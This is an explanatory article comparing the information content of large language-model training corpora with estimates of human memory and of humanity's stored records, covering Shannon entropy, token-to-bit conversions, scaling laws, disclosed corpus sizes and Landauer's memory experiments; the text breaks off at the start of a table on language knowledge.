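# How Much Data Language Models Train On, Compared with Human Memory and Human Records

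## What is being compared, and in what units?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a body of text and other data that its developers gather mostly from web pages, books and software code. The largest training corpora contain roughly 10^14 bits of information. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that one person's memory contains about 10^9 bits. All of humanity's books, tapes, discs and drives together contain more than 10^21 bits. The largest corpora therefore contain about 100,000 times as much information as one person's memory and about one ten-millionth as much as humanity's records.

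Forecasters care about the upper gap because models have improved largely by training on more text, and the text may run out. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compares the growth of training corpora with the supply of public human writing to estimate when that would happen. The lower gap is relevant to whether running out would matter. If people learn what they know from far less, a better learning method might need no more text than already exists. Both arguments rely on ratios of bits, but the bits in these three figures are not very comparable.

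### Bits and predictability

Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave the bit its technical meaning. A device with two stable positions, such as a relay, stores one bit. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible states, so ten relays, which have 1,024 joint states, store ten bits, and a decimal digit stores about 3.32. Shannon treated meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem, so a bit of a shopping list counts the same as a bit of a mathematical proof.

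Counting states is enough when every state is equally likely. For the general case Shannon introduced entropy, the average number of bits per outcome:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here p_i is the probability of outcome i, and −log₂ p_i is the number of bits that outcome is worth. Less likely outcomes are worth more bits. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit per toss. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads is worth 0.15 bits and tails is worth 3.32, so its entropy is the weighted average of the two, 0.47 bits per toss.

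A single toss takes at least one binary digit to encode, but encoding tosses in groups can bring the average below one digit per toss. For example, a code for pairs can use 0 for two heads, 10 for heads-tails, 110 for tails-heads and 111 for two tails. Two heads come up 81% of the time, so the average pair needs 1.29 digits, or about 0.65 per toss. Longer groups can bring the average arbitrarily close to 0.47 digits per toss, and no lossless code can go below that.

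English is highly predictable, so each letter carries less information than one drawn evenly from the alphabet, which would be worth 4.70 bits. Accounting for how common each letter is lowers this to 4.14 bits, and knowing the preceding letter lowers it to 3.56. Frequency tables cover only short sequences of letters, so Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, used a human guesser. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and was told the right answer after each miss. In one passage, the subject guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly on the first try.

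Shannon argued that an identical twin of the guesser could rebuild the whole passage from only the letters the guesser missed, with dashes for the rest, because the twin would make the same guesses at the same points. The letters replaced by dashes had taken up space on the page but carried no information that the twin lacked. From a longer version of the experiment, in which the subject knew the previous 100 letters, Shannon estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The samples were small and came from a single biography of Jefferson, but the rounded estimate of one bit per letter has held up well.

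Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, complain that people use the word "bit" both for the binary digits a file occupies and for the information in it. Here, stored bits are the size of the data as ordinarily saved, which for a text file is usually eight bits per character. Compressed bits are the size after removing everything predictable, which estimates the information content. In Hilbert and López's example, a printed word of average length takes 44 stored bits and, with the best text compressor they knew of, 6.7 compressed bits.

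No single factor converts raw size into compressed size, because the ratio depends on the material and on how good the predictor is. Raw video, for example, shrinks about sixtyfold. A compressed size is only an upper bound on the information in the material, since a better predictor might shrink it further. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) repeated the guessing game with modern language models as the guessers. The number of bits needed per character of web text was still falling slowly when the models had 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of a plateau, so the true entropy of English remains unknown.

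### Tokens, parameters and loss

Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. A token of English averages about 0.8 of a word, or about four bytes (32 bits) of stored text. Villalobos and colleagues measure corpora in tokens because some languages have no clear word boundaries and because file size depends heavily on compression. Token counts also vary with the tokenizer, and common ones produce anywhere from one token per two bytes to one per five.

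During training, the model takes a stretch of real text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. One of the models that Scheibner and colleagues studied computes probabilities for 100,278 possible tokens. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what the model has learned, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a language model. Scheibner and colleagues remark that the objective is essentially Shannon's guessing game.

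The score in this game is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is the average number of bits per token that someone who has the model would still need to reconstruct the text, just as Shannon's twin needed only the missed letters. The loss equals the entropy of the text plus a penalty for wrong probabilities. For the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, a model that assigned 50% to each side would have a loss of 1 bit per toss, of which 0.47 is entropy and 0.53 is penalty. A model that spread its probability evenly over 100,278 possible tokens would have a loss of 16.6 bits per token.

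Training software usually calculates loss with natural logarithms, which give a result in nats. Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts nats to bits. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) fitted a formula to DeepMind's training runs. The formula gives a loss of about 1.97 nats per token, or 2.85 bits, for Chinchilla, a model DeepMind trained in 2022. The same token takes up 32 bits in a file.

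Comparing this with Shannon's figure also requires dividing by the number of characters per token, a conversion that *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) explains. At four or five characters per token, this gives 0.6 to 0.7 bits per character, near the bottom of Shannon's range. The comparison is rough because Shannon's passages had only capital letters and spaces, while Chinchilla's corpus had punctuation and a little computer code.

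The 10^14 figure for training corpora counts compressed bits. A corpus of 35 trillion tokens is about 10^15 bits as stored, and 10^14 bits when compressed to 2.85 bits per token. Anybody who works from file sizes will therefore get a number about ten times larger.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data it trains on. The best-known version adds a floor that no amount of scaling removes, which should correspond to the entropy of the text, to two shortfalls, one that shrinks as the model gains parameters and one that shrinks as it trains on more tokens. Returns diminish steadily. In the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, training on ten times as many tokens divides the data shortfall by about 2.3. For Chinchilla, the floor is 2.62 bits per token and the two shortfalls are only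 0.12 and 0.11, so scaling can't remove most of the loss, and further improvements amount to hundredths of a bit. The floor is an extrapolation, though, and DeepMind's original fit to the same family of runs had it at 2.44.

The computing power needed to train a model grows roughly with its parameters multiplied by its training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to trade one against the other. Guidance from 2020 recommended using ten times the computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger and the corpus only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 training tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It used as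 much computing power as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. On a broad set of exam-style questions, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

Hoffmann and colleagues concede that one full-scale comparison is weak support for a law, and one of their three estimation methods implied about 70 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues traced this to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. Their refit gives about 20, in line with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows mathematically that the ratio hardly changes with the compute budget because the two shortfalls shrink at nearly the same rate, so reducing one never becomes a better use of compute than reducing the other.

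Developers have since gone far past 20 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately overtrain small models because they are cheap to use. According to *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, freely downloadable models from 2025 were trained at 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, and the ratio of tokens to parameters had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022.

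That trend counts active parameters. Many current models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the network processes each token, so their ratio of tokens to parameters depends greatly on whether one counts active or total parameters. The figures below come mostly from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*. The GPT-3 row follows from numbers in Hoffmann and colleagues, and the last row from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), whose corpus includes images as well as text.

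| Model | Year | Training tokens per parameter | Per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3-70B | 2024 | 214 | 214 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 | 484 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 82 | 2,800 |

Kimi K2 appears to follow the 2022 rule when measured by total parameters, but exceeds it 24-fold when measured by active parameters. Either way, a bigger budget now means training on more text than the rule alone would suggest, at least for models that people intend to run cheaply.

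### Stock, flow, capacity and retention

Two figures in bits can still measure different things. A stock is the amount of data that exists at some moment, such as a training corpus. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the words a child hears in a day. A flow added up over a period gives a total exposure, which, unlike a stock, counts repeats. The 1.4 trillion tokens in Chinchilla's training are an exposure. They include 3.4 passes through its copy of Wikipedia and only 13% of its stock of code.

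Capacity is the most that something could hold or carry. A 500-gigabyte disk has a capacity of 4 × 10^12 bits even when it is blank. Retention is what a learner has demonstrably kept, which only testing can measure. Landauer's figure of 10^9 bits estimates a person's retention, or functional memory, rather than how much a brain could physically store.

These measures can differ widely for a single learner, such as Chinchilla. Its exposure was 4.5 × 10^13 stored bits, or 4 × 10^12 compressed. Its parameters have a capacity of 1.1 × 10^12 bits, at the 16 bits apiece that DeepMind used for the training calculations. The amount it retained cannot be calculated from these figures, but it cannot exceed the capacity. Choosing stored exposure instead of capacity changes a comparison with a human being by a factor of forty.

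The ratio of 10^14 to 10^9, a hundred thousand to one, compares the data developers put into a model with what a person has retained. It is therefore weak evidence of which needs more data. A fair comparison would use either what each was exposed to or what each retained.

The figure of 10^21 comes from Hilbert and López's estimate of the world's storage capacity in 2007, which was about 300 exabytes (2.4 × 10^21 bits) if everything on the devices were optimally compressed. Their method removes repetition within a file but not between files, so it counts a film on a million discs a million times. It also adds up text, pictures, sound and video, which can use very different numbers of bits for the same words. They estimate that a word spoken over the telephone carries about 750 times as many compressed bits as the same word in print, because the recording also captures the pitch, the pace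 and whose voice it is. A language model trained on a transcript of the call would miss almost all of those bits, even though the transcript contains every word.

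## How many bits are in the largest training corpora?

The largest corpora that developers have disclosed contain about 30 to 45 trillion tokens, or about 10^14 compressed bits at roughly 3 bits per token. Developers report these token counts themselves and differ in what they count. The 3-bit figure is based on measurements of English and computer code and could be off by a factor of about two.

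### What developers have disclosed

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. BestHub's *How Qwen3 Achieves Multi-Stage Pretraining, Long-Context, and Thought-Controlled RL* breaks this down into more than 30 trillion tokens of general text, followed by about 5 trillion with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic data.

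Meta released Llama 4 in the same month, but sources disagree about how much data it was trained on. Epoch AI lists 30 trillion tokens for every Llama 4 model. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a table that quotes developers' own statements, lists about 40 trillion for the Scout version and about 22 trillion for Maverick. Meta probably assembled a pool of about 30 trillion tokens, then trained Scout on some of it more than once and Maverick on only part of it.

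Corpora have grown only a little since then. DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The Chinese company Meituan reports more than 35 trillion for *LongCat-2.0*. The largest count in a developer's own technical report appears to be 45 trillion tokens, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026).

| Model | Released | Tokens (trillions) | What the count includes |
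|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40 | Text and images |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | Text, some of it synthetic |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 30.5 | 15.5 of text, then 15 of mixed text and images |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 | Text only |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 30 | Text with repeats, nothing synthetic |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 45 | Text and images, with repeats |

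The top of this table is hard to compare with the rest because it includes images. DeepSeek used seven tokens of text-only data for every token of multimodal data, so about 39 trillion of its 45 trillion tokens are plain text, which is not far above Qwen3's total. The multimodal part is largely web pages and PDFs with both words and pictures, and DeepSeek doesn't report how many of its tokens are from images.

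In DeepSeek's design, an image token also represents over a thousand times as much raw data as a text token. It covers a square of 42 by 42 pixels, which takes up about 42,000 bits as uncompressed colour. If the corpus had just one trillion image tokens, their raw pixels would take up about thirty times as many bits as the other 44 trillion tokens. The model generates only text, so its loss doesn't measure the information in image tokens either. The bit figures below are therefore for text.

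Repeats matter more. Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is unusually open about them. Microsoft had 29.2 trillion unique tokens available and trained the model on 30 trillion, which looks like a single pass. In fact it read some sources several times and barely touched others:

| Source | Unique tokens available (trillions) | Tokens in training (trillions) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 2.22 |
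| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.65 |
| PDFs | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.53 |
| Web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| Other multilingual text | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Adding up the smaller of the two token counts in each row gives at most 17 trillion different tokens. The other 13 trillion or more were repeats. After this main run, Microsoft trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens from the same pool. Most developers publish only a total, so a count of 33 or 36 trillion could include a similar amount of repetition.

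The amount of text in a token also varies between tokenizers. The Korean model in *Motif 3* (2026) has a tokenizer that can merge several words into one token, so it needs fewer tokens for the same text. Its developers put its corpus at 12.5 trillion tokens and estimate that any of the other tokenizers they compared would turn the same text into more than 15 trillion. They based this estimate on samples of English, Korean and mathematics, not the whole corpus. A 20% difference between two models' token counts may therefore reflect their tokenizers rather than the amount of text.

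Outsiders can rarely check developers' claims about their training data. DeepSeek (2026) describes V4's training data only as public information from the internet and licensed datasets, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* points out that V4's technical paper names no datasets or license sources. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is an exception because its developers released the training data. That corpus has 22 trillion tokens, and the developers used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in pre-training.

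### From tokens to bits

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a good example for converting tokens to bits because its 33 trillion training tokens are all text. There are three reasonable ways to count the bits.

The simplest measure is the size of the text as a file. At four bytes per token, 33 trillion tokens take up 132 terabytes, or 1.1 × 10^15 stored bits. Scheibner and colleagues measured between 3.6 and 4.8 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer and the kind of text, with poetry at the low end and web pages at the high end. At the web-page rate, the corpus would be about 20% larger.

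The text can also be stored as a list of token numbers. DeepSeek's tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each number takes 17 bits (2^17 is 131,072), and the corpus comes to 5.6 × 10^14 bits. The tokenizer nearly halves the size of the text without predicting anything, because it replaces common strings of letters with single numbers.

The last way is to count compressed bits. At 3 per token, the corpus comes to 10^14.

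| Accounting | Bits per token | Bits in 33 trillion tokens | Tokens needed for 10^14 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text | 32 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 3.1 trillion |
| Token numbers | 17 | 5.6 × 10^14 | 5.9 trillion |
| Compressed | 3 | 1.0 × 10^14 | 33 trillion |

Today's largest corpora come to 10^14 bits only when compressed. In uncompressed text, 10^14 bits is about 3 trillion tokens, which was a large corpus in 2023. Epoch AI lists 2.6 trillion tokens for Falcon-180B and 3.0 trillion for Qwen-72B, both from the second half of that year.

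### Is 3 bits per token the right rate?

Shannon's 1951 guessing experiment provides one check. In one version, the subject guessed each letter until getting it right, and Shannon tallied how often this took one guess, two guesses, and so on. He used these tallies to calculate both ends of his estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter.

Suppose a subject needs one guess for 80% of letters and two guesses for the other 20%. A second person who would make exactly the same guesses could rebuild the passage from the list of guess numbers alone, so the passage can't contain more information than the list. The list has an entropy of at most 0.72 bits per letter, which is therefore an upper bound for the passage.

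The same tallies could come from a subject who was certain of 60% of the letters and had narrowed each of the other 40% to two equally likely letters. Half of those uncertain letters would be guessed right the first time, so the tallies would again be 80% on the first guess and 20% on the second. The uncertainty would be one bit for each of the uncertain letters, which averages to 0.4 bits per letter over the whole text. This is the lower bound for an ideal guesser, who always names the most likely remaining letter, because no text that produces these tallies can have a lower entropy.

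Web text averages 4.79 characters per token with one of the tokenizers that Scheibner and colleagues used. Shannon's range therefore becomes 2.9 to 6.2 bits per token, which puts a rate of 3 bits per token near the bottom. Shannon's rounded figure of one bit per letter would give 4.8 bits per token and 1.6 × 10^14 bits for DeepSeek's corpus.

The low end is better supported. The models that Scheibner and colleagues tested scored within Shannon's bounds when given 100 characters of context, as in Shannon's experiment, and did better with the longer contexts that language models normally have. Chinchilla's loss of 2.85 bits per token also favours a rate near 3.

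Newer corpora contain much more code, which is easier to predict than prose. Microsoft trained 183 small models on different mixtures of web pages, code and other data to see how the mixture affected the loss on each. The lowest losses per token were about 2.25 on web pages and 1 on code. Assuming these are in nats, as is usual, they equal about 3.2 bits and 1.4 bits. The models had at most about 3 billion parameters, and a full-sized one would presumably have lower losses on both.

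Code makes up 55% of the tokens in the *MAI-Thinking-1* corpus. If the rest of the corpus has as many bits per token as web text, the average is 2.3 bits per token, and the 30 trillion tokens come to 7 × 10^13 bits. Correcting for code does not change the order of magnitude. Other languages are a bigger unknown, since these measurements don't give the number of bits per token for languages such as Hindi or Korean.

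Reading a compressed file requires the predictor, which takes up space too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which at 16 bits each would add 2.6 × 10^13 bits, about a quarter of the size of the compressed corpus. Scheibner and colleagues deliberately leave out the predictor's size. A compression program that starts from nothing has to learn the language as it goes, while their models learned it beforehand, and they consider the second situation closer to what people usually mean by the entropy of English. The 10^14 figure also leaves out the predictor's size.

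A second copy of a document adds almost nothing to a corpus's compressed size, because the compressor can refer back to the first. Counting each of the 17 trillion different tokens in Microsoft's run once, at the same rates for code and prose, gives about 4 × 10^13 bits. So 10^14 bits is a fair figure for the text a model processes during training, but the information in the corpus could easily be half that or less.

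Stored size can also grow without any new information. Microsoft trained on Wikipedia's raw markup because it worked better than a cleaned-up version, though the markup is about three times as long as the plain text. Compression with a good predictor would remove much of this difference in size. This is one reason to prefer compressed bits when comparing corpora, even though stored bits are much easier to measure.

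### How fast corpora have grown

Epoch AI keeps a list of the training datasets behind notable models and estimates that those for language models are growing 3.7-fold a year. The oldest language model on the list, from Johns Hopkins University in 2010, had 6.4 million datapoints, which for a language model are words or tokens. Some later entries show how far corpora have come:

| Model | Date | Dataset size |
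|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1 billion |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 11 billion |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 370 billion |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion |

The growth was far from steady. OpenAI's datasets grew 370-fold in the two years between GPT-1 and GPT-3, while the increase from Llama 3 to Qwen3 was 2.4-fold in one year. Using only the 2010 model and Qwen3 gives average growth of about 2.9-fold a year, so the estimate of 3.7-fold depends somewhat on which models are included.

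Disclosed corpora have since fallen behind that trend. If the largest had continued to grow 3.7-fold a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, it would have passed 200 trillion by September 2026. DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens are only a quarter more than Qwen3's, and some of them are from images.

Microsoft and DeepSeek could both have reported larger corpora, so the size of their corpora doesn't show that developers had run out of text. Microsoft left at least 12 trillion unique tokens unused, most of them in its multilingual and general web collections, while it trained on its mathematics data more than five times. Its searches for the best mixture favoured repeating good sources over using more of the weaker ones. DeepSeek removed text written by weaker models and poor machine translations because it judged that these mostly restate what other documents already contain.

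The other possible explanation is that the largest corpora are no longer the ones that developers disclose.

### Estimating the corpora that developers don't disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the corpus sizes of their leading models, and neither do some developers that release model weights. The *synthetic pretraining tracker* lists the token counts of Grok-1 and Mistral Large 2 as undisclosed. Alibaba gave a figure for Qwen3 but did not disclose the training data of a 2026 successor, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

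Outsiders can still make an estimate from computing power. When a token passes through a model, each active parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training therefore needs about six operations per active parameter per token. If C is the total number of operations and N is the number of active parameters, the number of training tokens D is

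$$D \approx \frac{C}{6N}$$

The formula explains the disagreement about Llama 4. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.1 × 10^24 operations for Scout and 2.2 × 10^24 for Maverick. Both models have 17 billion active parameters, so the formula gives 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick, the same counts as in the tracker. Epoch's compute estimates therefore seem to use the number of tokens each model processed in training, even though its dataset column lists 30 trillion for both.

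Such agreement is little evidence of how well the method works on a secret corpus. When a model's token count is published, outsiders normally estimate compute by multiplying parameters by tokens, so dividing that compute by parameters just returns the published count. The method is informative only when the compute estimate comes from elsewhere, such as the number of chips, the length of the run and how efficiently the chips worked, each of which adds its own error.

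OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, shows how these estimates can go wrong. Epoch AI lists it at 4.9 × 10^24 operations and 1.5 × 10^14 tokens, which are consistent if the model has about 5.4 billion active parameters. A corpus of 150 trillion tokens would be more than three times as large as any in the first table above, at 4.8 × 10^15 bits stored or 4.5 × 10^14 bits compressed.

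This is hard to believe given the figures for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model OpenAI released on the same day. Epoch lists that model at 5.5 × 10^23 operations and 23 trillion tokens. The larger model took nine times the compute but has only about 1.4 times as many active parameters, so the same formula implies that it was trained on about six and a half times as much text. OpenAI had no obvious reason to train two sibling models on such different amounts.

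A more likely explanation is that much of the compute went into reinforcement learning rather than training on a corpus. Developers of reasoning models usually add this stage, in which the model generates many attempted solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Generating those attempts takes a lot of computing power, and the formula counts all of it as if it were used to process training text. If half of the operations went into that stage, the estimate would fall to 75 trillion tokens, and some of those could be repeats of a smaller corpus.

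On the other hand, 150 trillion tokens would give gpt-oss-120b about 28,000 tokens for each of its 5.4 billion active parameters, and Alibaba has trained a model at a higher ratio. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on the same 36 trillion tokens as the larger ones, or 60,000 tokens per parameter. But Alibaba already had that corpus for the whole family. The gpt-oss-120b figure is best treated as a rough ceiling, not as a number OpenAI disclosed that can be compared directly with Qwen3's 36 trillion.

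For a fully closed model, the number of active parameters is also secret, so we can't calculate the number of training tokens from compute alone. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. That would be enough for 7 trillion tokens if the model had 500 billion active parameters, or 35 trillion if it had 100 billion.

An assumption about the ratio of tokens to active parameters, r, can replace the missing parameter count. Substituting N = D/r into the formula gives

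$$D \approx \sqrt{\frac{rC}{6}}$$

For a given amount of compute, the estimated number of training tokens scales with the square root of the ratio of tokens to active parameters, so a twentyfold error in the ratio changes the estimate by a factor of only 4.5. The largest run in Epoch's table is Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10^25 operations. A hypothetical closed model with ten times that compute would have trained on about 42 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of 20, or about 190 trillion at the ratio of 400 that DeepSeek used for V3. At 3 bits per token, that is between 1.2 × 10^14 and 5.6 × 10^14 compressed bits.

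## How much does a person remember?

The usual figure for how much one person remembers, about 1 billion bits (125 megabytes), comes from *How Much do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986). Landauer estimated it in several ways, from how fast people learn, how fast they forget and how much they need to know for everyday tasks, and got results from 0.5 to 3.4 billion bits. Estimates that start from the number of connections in the brain are ten thousand to a million times larger, because they count what the brain could hold if every connection stored data perfectly.

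### From test scores to bits

Landauer worked at Bell Communications Research, a telephone research company. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future. An engineer can find a line's capacity by comparing what comes out with what went in. Landauer made this comparison using published experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short pieces of music, then took a test minutes to days later.

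Many of the tests were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so even a vague memory could help someone pick the right answer. People can also guess correctly, so researchers often tested a second group who had never seen the material. The difference between the groups' scores shows how much the first group learned from the material.

Test scores can be converted into bits, as this invented example shows. Suppose people who have read a passage get 90% of true-or-false questions right, and people who haven't read it get 50%. Non-readers are missing one bit of information per question. Readers are still missing 0.47 bits, the entropy of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, so reading supplied 0.53 bits per question. If non-readers could get 80% right from general knowledge, reading would have supplied only 0.25 bits per question. If there were 100 questions on which non-readers scored 50%,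 and the passage took 30 seconds to read, readers would have retained 53 bits, or 1.8 bits per second of reading.

This works only if the questions cover everything a reader might remember. If a reader also remembers the typeface or an odd turn of phrase, the questions don't measure that.

Merkle reports that Landauer found people remembered very nearly two bits per second for every kind of material. These bits are closer to compressed bits than to stored bits, because comparing readers with non-readers removes whatever a person could have guessed without reading.

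### A calculation with pictures

In a picture-recognition test, people look at a long series of pictures, then pick the old picture from each of several pairs containing one old and one new. To convert their scores to bits, Landauer imagined that people remember each picture only as a random code of *b* binary digits. In this model, mistakes happen when a new picture gets the same code as one already in memory.

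Any particular stored code matches the new picture's code with probability 2^−b. If there are *n* pictures in memory, the chance that none of them matches is (1 − 2^−b)^n, and in that case the person answers correctly. Otherwise both pictures seem familiar, and the person guesses and is right half the time. The proportion of correct answers, *p*, is therefore

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 2^{-b}\right)^n$$

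Solving for the length of the code gives

$$b = -\log_2\left[1 - (2p-1)^{1/n}\right]$$

Ferrara, Furlong and colleagues (2017), in *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood*, used this formula on children aged four and six. The children saw 100 pictures of everyday objects for three seconds each, with a few repeats mixed in, and earned stickers for spotting any picture that came up twice in a row. Nobody told them to remember the pictures. When the new picture in a pair showed a different kind of object, such as a phone instead of a doll, the children chose correctly 96.5% of the time. The calculation is:

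1. 2*p* − 1 = 0.93
2. 0.93^(1/100) = 0.999275
3. 1 − 0.999275 = 0.000725
4. −log₂ 0.000725 = 10.43

So each picture needs 10.43 bits. That is about 1,040 bits for the whole set, or 3.5 bits per second of viewing.

Landauer's own range, from earlier experiments with adults, was 10 to 14 bits per picture. Adults in a 2008 experiment saw 2,500 pictures and scored 92%, which works out at 13.8 bits per picture. The children scored higher, but their figure in bits is lower because telling 100 pictures from new ones takes shorter codes than telling 2,500 from new ones. The difference therefore doesn't show that adults remember more per picture. If the children had scored 96.5% on the larger set, the formula would have given 15.1 bits.

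Errors in the scores have little effect on the estimate because the formula uses a logarithm. For example, sources disagree about the score in an experiment in which the psychologist Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 pictures. Ferrara and colleagues give it as 83%, while *Visual memory* puts it above 90% even after a week. The formula gives 14.6 bits for 83% and 15.5 bits for 90%.

The choice of picture to pair with the one on the screen matters more. Some of the children had to distinguish pairs such as a whole lemon and a sliced one, and were still right about 87% of the time, so they had evidently remembered more than the kind of object. Ferrara and colleagues add four bits for this, bringing the total to 14.43 bits per picture, but they took the four bits from the assumptions of the 2008 study rather than measuring them. The model gives the length of the shortest random code that could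 produce the scores, which they caution is not the true capacity of visual memory.

### From seconds to a lifetime

Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day and retains two bits per second gains about 42 million bits a year. Over 70 years that comes to 2.9 × 10^9 bits.

This estimate ignores most forgetting, because a test given a few days later measures the early losses but not those of the following decades. Landauer therefore also used estimates of how fast people forget. In a simple model where the same person loses 2% of everything in memory each year, the total at age 70 would be about 1.6 × 10^9 bits. At 5% a year, it would be about 0.8 × 10^9. Forgetting would have to be much faster than that to bring the estimate well below a billion.

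*Visual memory* describes a study in which people recognized almost all of their high-school classmates' yearbook photographs 50 years after graduating. But they had seen those faces every day for years, so the result may not apply to something seen once for five seconds.

In *How Much Information Is There In the World?*, the computer scientist Michael Lesk lists Landauer's five estimates as 1.8, 3.4, 2.0, 1.4 and 0.5 billion bits, but doesn't say which method produced each one. Their average is 1.8 billion bits, or 227 megabytes. Lesk also writes that people retain about a byte per second, which would add up to 2 gigabytes over a lifetime of two billion seconds, about nine times that average. He probably meant a bit per second, which would give 250 megabytes, close to the average.

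The agreement between the five estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because those based on learning rates all multiply a laboratory rate by the same lifetime, so they agree whenever the rates do. Estimating how much people need to know is a more independent check. As part of this check, Landauer used a dictionary study to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and calculated that specifying the sounds of a word takes 30 to 50 bits. But even 40,000 words at 50 bits each make only 2 million bits, so almost all of the estimated billion bits has to come from other knowledge.

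In *On Counting Wisps* (2015), the psychologist Chris Westbury remembers hearing Landauer give a new estimate at a 2002 conference of 4 × 10^8 bits for word knowledge alone. Westbury found even this implausibly low for a human mind. He also points out that Robert Hooke made a similar estimate in 1666 by multiplying the speed of his thoughts by his lifespan. Hooke got 2 × 10^9 bits for himself and a twentieth of that for the average person.

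### Criticism and Landauer's reply

Lawrence Hunter criticized Landauer's paper in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), published in the same journal. The title of Landauer's reply states its main point: *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). A person who has learned a billion bits might have room for many more.

Even as an estimate of what people remember, the figure could be too low. In *How Big Is Human Memory, or On Being Just Useful Enough*, Dudai (1997) asks how researchers can be sure they are measuring what is in memory and not just what a person can retrieve at the time. Someone who can't recall a name may still pick it out of a list, so a better test might find more. Merkle notes that Landauer didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle. In Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity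 10-Fold*, the psychologist Paul Reber says that much of what the brain knows is unconscious, including how to speak, move and express emotions. He considers the total almost impossible to quantify.

On the other hand, multiplying a laboratory rate by every waking second assumes that people learn as much on a familiar commute as when looking at new pictures in an experiment. That assumption would make the figure too high.

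*The SP theory of intelligence and the representation and processing of knowledge* (2016) separately estimates that the average person's knowledge takes up 1,300 megabytes in compressed form, or about 10^10 bits. The estimate assumes that the brain can compress all kinds of knowledge by a factor of three. It is ten times Landauer's rounded figure, and Merkle expected Landauer's estimate to be off by about that much.

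### How many bits does it take to know a language?

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, tried to measure one part of memory, knowledge of English, more carefully. For each aspect of the language, they estimated a learner's initial uncertainty and subtracted the uncertainty that remains in an adult. The difference is the information the learner must have acquired.

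| What the speaker knows | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
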